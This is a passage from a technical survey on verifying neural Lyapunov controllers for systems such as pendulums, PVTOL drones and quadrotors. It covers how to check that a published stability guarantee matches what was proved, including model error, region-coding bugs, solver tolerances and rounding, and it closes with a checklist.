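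To separate the effect of the controller's weights on verification from the effect of its control law, an engineer could take one verified controller and add pairs of hidden units that cancel, as in the four-unit network for u = −x. The control law, V and the region would stay the same while the bounds loosened. Timing the proof as the cancelling weights grow would show how much this kind of looseness slows a modern verifier. Finding out how much of it ordinary training produces would need a different experiment. The engineer could hold V fixed and train several networks to imitate the same controller, with and without a weight penalty, although their control laws would agree only approximately.

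Several published comparisons come close to a fair test:

- Wei and colleagues changed only the Lipschitz limit on V, with four seeds, one machine and one verifier. This is the nearest match, but the limit applies to V instead of the controller, and the comparison lists no region sizes beside the times.
- Ledesma Martin and Pauli timed the verifier without retraining in their region-expansion test, but only on systems with two state variables.
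- Wu and colleagues removed gradient search from their own method, but they timed training and proof together.
- Shi and colleagues changed only the way that training splits the box, but the regions ended up very different in size.
- Yang and colleagues ran two verifiers on the same trained models, although the condition being proved changed too.

None of these comparisons both varies how the controller is trained and times the final proof over regions of equal size. The full-state quadrotor would suit such a test because its proof takes long enough that start-up time doesn't matter but can still be repeated over many seeds.

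## Checking that the published guarantee is the one that was proved

A proof time or region size is of little use if the verifier proved something other than what the paper states. A published guarantee applies to a particular system, region and kind of convergence, and it depends on a solver's answer. Researchers have found several kinds of faults in early neural Lyapunov work, so an engineer who plans to rely on a result should check all four.

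### Whether the proved system is the real one

Dai and colleagues prove stability for a neural network model that they fitted to simulated motion. They subtract the network's output at the target and add the target, so the target is an equilibrium of the model however well the network fits the data. They prove that V(f̂(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x), where f̂(x) is the next state that the model predicts under the trained controller.

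Let f(x) be the true next state, e(x) its distance from the prediction, and L_V the Lipschitz constant of V. Then

V(f(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) + L_V·e(x).

The last term acts like the fixed tolerance described earlier, so if e(x) never exceeds some e_max, V settles at or below L_V·e_max/κ under the same conditions. With L_V = 1, κ = 0.1 and e_max = 0.01, V could stay at 0.1 forever.

Dai and colleagues report a mean squared error, which does not bound e(x). Their value for the 3D quadrotor, about 10⁻⁴, could come from a model that is off by 0.01 everywhere or from one that is exact on 99.99% of the samples and off by 1 on the rest.

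Near the target, even a small model error can reverse the conclusion. Suppose the model predicts x(t+1) = 0.99x and the true system follows x(t+1) = 1.01x, for x between −1 and 1. With V(x) = |x| and κ = 0.01, the proof for the model is correct. The mean squared error is only about 0.00013, yet the true state's distance from the target grows by 1% per step. To guarantee that the true state approaches the target, the error relative to the distance from the target would have to be below κ, but here it is 0.02.

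Dai and colleagues compare their approach with LQR, whose quadratic V can also rise along the true motion because LQR relies on a linear model. The comparison holds far from the target but is weaker close to it. A linearisation has the exact slopes of the true dynamics at the target, so its error shrinks with the square of the distance to the target, and a controller that stabilises the linear model also stabilises the true system in some neighbourhood. A fitted network does not guarantee this unless somebody bounds the error in its slopes.

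Their simulations do use the physical equations. The 10,000 starting states for the 2D quadrotor came from a box with about twice the volume of the verified one, so the four failures do not contradict the proof. In the two-dimensional slices they plotted, the neural controller failed only from starts outside the verified box. The simulations are good evidence that the controller works, but sampling can miss failures.

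Zhou and colleagues, who also learn the physics, account for model error in the proof through the minimum rate of decrease given earlier. At each sample, the real and learned motions differ by at most the largest fitting error, and between samples the difference can grow no faster than their Lipschitz constants allow. If V falls along the learned motion faster than this difference could raise it, V also falls along the real motion.

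For the unicycle, V has to fall at a rate of at least 0.1. No differentiable V can fall that fast near the target, because its rate of change goes to zero there. With dx/dt = −x and V(x) = x², for example, V falls at a rate of 2x², which is below 0.1 whenever x is within about 0.22 of the target. A larger model error means the proof has to leave out a larger neighbourhood of the target.

Wu and colleagues object that the assumption of a neural model rarely holds in real systems, and they verify the physical equations instead. Dai and colleagues chose a neural model because accurate equations for contact, friction or soft robots are hard to write down, while measurements are plentiful. In 2019, a reviewer of *Neural Lyapunov Control* raised the related concern that the method did not address unknown dynamics, such as those of a real robot.

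Wu and colleagues prove their theorem for a system that moves in steps of 0.05 seconds, and nothing in the theorem bounds the difference between that system and the continuous-time one it approximates. Their bounds on the next state are those of the simplest conversion, which adds the current rate of change multiplied by the step length. Their pendulum has a mass of 0.15 kg on a 0.5 m rod and a torque limit of 6 N·m, which can accelerate it at 160 radians per second squared. Over one step at full torque, a real pendulum turns about 0.2 radians further than this update predicts, which is twice the half-width of the small box around the target that the proof leaves out. The gap is much smaller wherever the controller uses little torque.

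### Whether the code checks the stated region

For PVTOL, the planar drone with six state variables, Wu and colleagues state their conditions for every x with 0.1 ≤ ‖x‖∞ ≤ 1. The norm ‖x‖∞ is the largest absolute value among the coordinates, so the conditions should cover the whole box except a small cube around the target. Yang and colleagues found that the released code applied the lower limit to the smallest absolute value instead.

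Two coordinates are enough to show the difference:

| State | Largest coordinate | Smallest coordinate | Stated region includes it | Code checked it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.9) | 0.9 | 0.5 | yes | yes |
| (0.05, 0.9) | 0.9 | 0.05 | yes | no |
| (0.05, 0.05) | 0.05 | 0.05 | no | no |

The code therefore skipped every state with at least one coordinate within 0.1 of its target value. In six dimensions, the remaining states fill 0.9⁶ of the box, or about 53%, whereas the stated region fills 99.9999%. The skipped states are ordinary ones, such as a drone that is level, at rest and at the right height but 0.9 to one side, which has five coordinates at zero.

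Because of the skipped 47%, no part of the published PVTOL region has a proof of convergence, not even the states the code did check. Those states form 64 separate corner boxes. A trajectory that starts in one of them must cross unchecked states, where V may rise, to reach the target, unless a single jump brings all six coordinates within 0.1 of it.

None of the usual signs of trouble appeared. Wu and colleagues reported success in all ten runs, and Yang and colleagues reproduced those results with the code public on 10 December 2023. Wu and colleagues corrected the region in the 29 December version, but that version could not finish training. The abstract's claim to the first automated method that returns a provably stable controller therefore no longer holds for PVTOL.

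An engineer can test for this error by drawing random states from the stated region and checking whether the solver's constraints admit each one. Here each state had a 47% chance of being wrongly excluded, so ten states would have exposed the error with a probability above 99.8%. A second test is to plant a violation in the region and confirm that the verifier finds it.

The theorem requires the controller's action at the target to be nearly correct, and this also needs checking after training. Wu and colleagues write that the action that holds the system at the target is zero in three of their four systems, but by their printed equations it is nonzero in two. It is 0.1 for the path-tracking vehicle, and in PVTOL each rotor must supply 19.6 newtons to hover.

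### Whether the results reproduce

Yang and colleagues mention errors and reproducibility problems in *Neural Lyapunov Control* in a parenthesis in their limitations section, with a link instead of a description. They do not name the affected systems, identify the errors or say whether the paper's researchers responded. Their remark is a reason to look further, but it does not by itself establish that the paper has these problems.

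Li and colleagues give the most specific account of a fault. They report that the released code forced the action to be zero at the target on the path-following task. The controller u = −0.5d − θ, where d is the distance from the path and θ the angle error, also gives zero action at the target. Under this controller, the vehicle of Wu and colleagues (speed 2, wheelbase 1, path curvature 0.1) settles 0.2 to one side of the path, where u = 0.1.

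The system does not move at that resting point, so V does not decrease there, and a sound verifier would return the point as a counterexample. The proof can pass only if the excluded neighbourhood of the target contains the resting point. *Lyapunov Stability Learning with Nonlinear Control via Inductive Biases* (2025) warns more generally that the excluded neighbourhood can produce results that fool the verifier.

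In the broadest rerun, Wu and colleagues trained with the method from *Neural Lyapunov Control* and with that of Zhou and colleagues, using ten random seeds for each.

| Method | System | Runs that succeeded | Average region | Largest region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Neural Lyapunov Control* | Pendulum, no torque limit | 100% | 11 | 22 |
| *Neural Lyapunov Control* | Pendulum, 6 N·m limit | 20% | 13 | 66 |
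| Zhou and colleagues | Pendulum, 6 N·m limit | 30% | 1 | 7 |
| *Neural Lyapunov Control* | Path tracking, radius 1.0 | 100% | 0.5 | 0.76 |
| *Neural Lyapunov Control* | Path tracking, radius 1.5 | 80% | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| Zhou and colleagues | Path tracking, radius 0.8 | 10% | 0.1 | 0.56 |

The method of Zhou and colleagues also produced no proof on the cartpole or PVTOL.

The average region sizes are easy to misread because Wu and colleagues count a failed run as a region of size zero. On the pendulum with a torque limit, the method averaged 13 over ten runs, but only two runs succeeded. Those two averaged about 65, roughly the same as the average for Wu and colleagues' own method.

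A failure in this table means that the run produced no proof within the time limit, which on the pendulum was 10 minutes for *Neural Lyapunov Control* and 16 minutes for Zhou and colleagues. Wu and colleagues were also testing competitors of their own method, on problems they had partly changed. The reruns support only the conclusion that the early method reproduces on two-variable systems with generous limits and becomes unreliable when the limits tighten. They do not cover the two-link robot or the ducted fan, the larger systems to which the remark by Yang and colleagues would apply.

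Published claims can also change between versions. The abstract of *Neural Lyapunov Control* in the conference proceedings gives wheeled-vehicle path tracking and humanoid robot balancing as examples. The abstract of the online version, last revised in September 2022, refers only to "challenging control problems". Anyone who reports a failed reproduction should state which version of the paper and code they used.

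Reproduction cannot replace the other checks, though. The PVTOL result reproduced perfectly while the code still had the error.

### Whether the solver's answer is a proof

*Neural Lyapunov Control* attributes its full guarantee to the completeness of its solver, dReal, but dReal has a weaker property called delta-completeness. dReal takes a small positive number δ and a formula that describes a counterexample. It returns either "unsat", which means that no state satisfies the formula, or "delta-sat", which means that some state satisfies a version of the formula in which every inequality is looser by δ. When only the looser formula has a solution, either answer is correct.

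In the earlier example, dx/dt = −x and V(x) = x². If we exclude the states within r of the target, a counterexample would need |x| ≥ r and −2x² ≥ 0, which no state satisfies. The looser formula replaces the second condition with −2x² ≥ −δ, which holds for every state within √(δ/2) of the target. With δ = 0.001 that distance is about 0.022, so if r is smaller, dReal may report a counterexample that does not exist. Avoiding this at a smaller r requires a much smaller δ, and dReal usually takes longer when δ is smaller.

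An "unsat" answer still rules out every counterexample to the exact condition, so the guarantee comes from the soundness of "unsat". Delta-completeness only ensures that the solver can always return one of its two answers.

Loosening the Lyapunov condition weakens the guarantee, because fewer states count as counterexamples. *Neural Lyapunov Control* loosened it for the two-link robot and the ducted fan. If the verified condition is dV/dt ≤ 0.001 instead of dV/dt < 0, V can climb from 0.5 to a threshold of 0.6 in 100 seconds without violating it. The claim of an "end-to-end correctness guarantee" is therefore too strong for those two systems.

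Mixed-integer solvers have a different weakness. If the limits on a ReLU unit's input are invalid, the search can leave out some states. Suppose a unit's input is 5 at some state, but the encoding uses an upper limit of 1. The constraints then require the unit's output to be at least 5 and at most 1. No output satisfies both, so the solver excludes that state and misses any violation there.

Wu and colleagues point out that a fixed large limit does not solve this, because ten times a Lyapunov function V is also a Lyapunov function, and training can move from one to the other. They therefore recompute the limits by interval arithmetic and apply the largest absolute value to every unit, which loosens the encoding but keeps it valid. They also derive bounds on each system's dynamics by hand. For the cartpole, they split the equations into six functions and bound each one separately. A mistake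 in any of these derivations would invalidate the proof without producing an error message.

Users also have to copy the networks into the verifier by hand, which *Lyapunov Stability Learning with Nonlinear Control via Inductive Biases* describes as a burden. If the copy rounds the weights or leaves out the actuator limits, the proof applies to a different controller.

### Rounding in bound propagation

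Bound propagation is sound when the arithmetic is exact, but a computer rounds every operation. In single precision, rounding can change a number between 8 and 16 by about 5 × 10⁻⁷. The neural V of Yang and colleagues contains the difference between a network's output at x and at the target. If both outputs are near 10, that difference can be wrong by about 10⁻⁶, however small V is. With V(x) = |x| and a margin of 0.05|x|, as in an earlier example, an error of that size exceeds the margin at every state within about 0.00002 of the target.

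Rounding can also matter far from the target. A verifier stops splitting a piece as soon as its bound reaches zero, so some pieces pass by a tiny margin. The lidar quadrotor proof of Shi and colleagues involved 2.7 billion pieces. If the bounds of the pieces that passed were spread evenly between −0.001 and 0, about 0.1% would lie within 10⁻⁶ of zero, where single precision cannot reliably separate a pass from a failure.

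Even when the verifier wrongly passes such a piece, the condition usually still holds there, because the bound is usually looser than the true value. The risk is therefore small for a practical controller. But the possibility of a wrong pass makes the result very strong numerical evidence rather than a mathematical proof.

The verifier can account for rounding error in two ways. It can round each lower limit down and each upper limit up to the next number the computer can store, so that the true range lies inside the computed one. It can also accept a piece only if its bound is below zero by more than the accumulated rounding error. The second method fails at the target, where the true value is exactly zero, so the area around the target needs a separate argument, such as the eigenvalue calculation for a quadratic V.

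The documented faults in neural Lyapunov proofs are in the code around the solver. In the PVTOL case, that code gave the mixed-integer program the wrong region. Verifiers also give wrong answers, as Agate's penalties in the 2026 verification competition showed. Even under that year's stricter rules, a wrong proof is detected only if another tool finds a counterexample.

### Gaps that later work closed

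Most later papers, including those by Yang and colleagues, Shi and colleagues, Li and colleagues, and Wei and colleagues, verify the physical equations, which removes the fitting error of the 2021 work. The competition's Lyapunov benchmark still uses a fitted model, so solving it proves nothing about the quadrotor's actual equations. Yang and colleagues assume that only the starting state is uncertain. Wei and colleagues allow bounded disturbances, which brings their theorem closer to hardware.

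Later conditions also solved the problem that a discrete-time system can leave a sublevel set. Several 2025 and 2026 papers, including those by Li and colleagues and by Wei and colleagues, still leave the problem near the target unresolved.

General-purpose verifiers have reduced hand-written code, since the user supplies a box and a computation graph. But Shi and colleagues load training subregions into the verifier, which adds a new way for coverage to fail. Some verifiers, such as that of Wei and colleagues, also still use tolerances. Reruns over several seeds have become more common, as in the work of Li and colleagues and of Wei and colleagues, but complete proofs are still rarely repeated independently.

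### A checklist

| What to check | How to check it | Case behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Physics | Find out which equations and time step the verifier received. For a fitted model, ask for the largest error over the region instead of the average. | Dai and colleagues, 3D quadrotor |
| Region | Draw random states from the stated region and confirm that the solver's constraints admit each one. For saved subregions, compare the total volume with that of the box. | Wu and colleagues, PVTOL |
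| Target | Compute the action and the next state at the target. | *Neural Lyapunov Control*, path following |
| Excluded neighbourhood | Read off its size in physical units and ask what the proof shows about a state inside it. | *Neural Lyapunov Control*, path following |
| Sublevel set | Confirm that no step from inside the set can leave the box. | Two-step method in discrete time |
| Networks | Run the verifier's copy and the deployed controller on the same random states and compare the actions. | Hand-copied networks in SMT solvers |
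| ReLU limits | Evaluate every unit at random states and confirm that its input stays within the limits. | Scale of V, raised by Wu and colleagues |
| Tolerances | Write out the exact condition that the solver proved, and note whether each tolerance makes it stricter or looser. | *Neural Lyapunov Control*, two-link robot and ducted fan |
| Rounding | Ask which precision the verifier used and whether it rounds outward. Recompute the narrowest passes in higher precision. | Wrong results in the 2026 competition show that tools can err, though their cause may not be rounding |
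| Reproduction | Train from several seeds under a time limit fixed in advance, count the failures and record the code version. | Reruns by Wu and colleagues |
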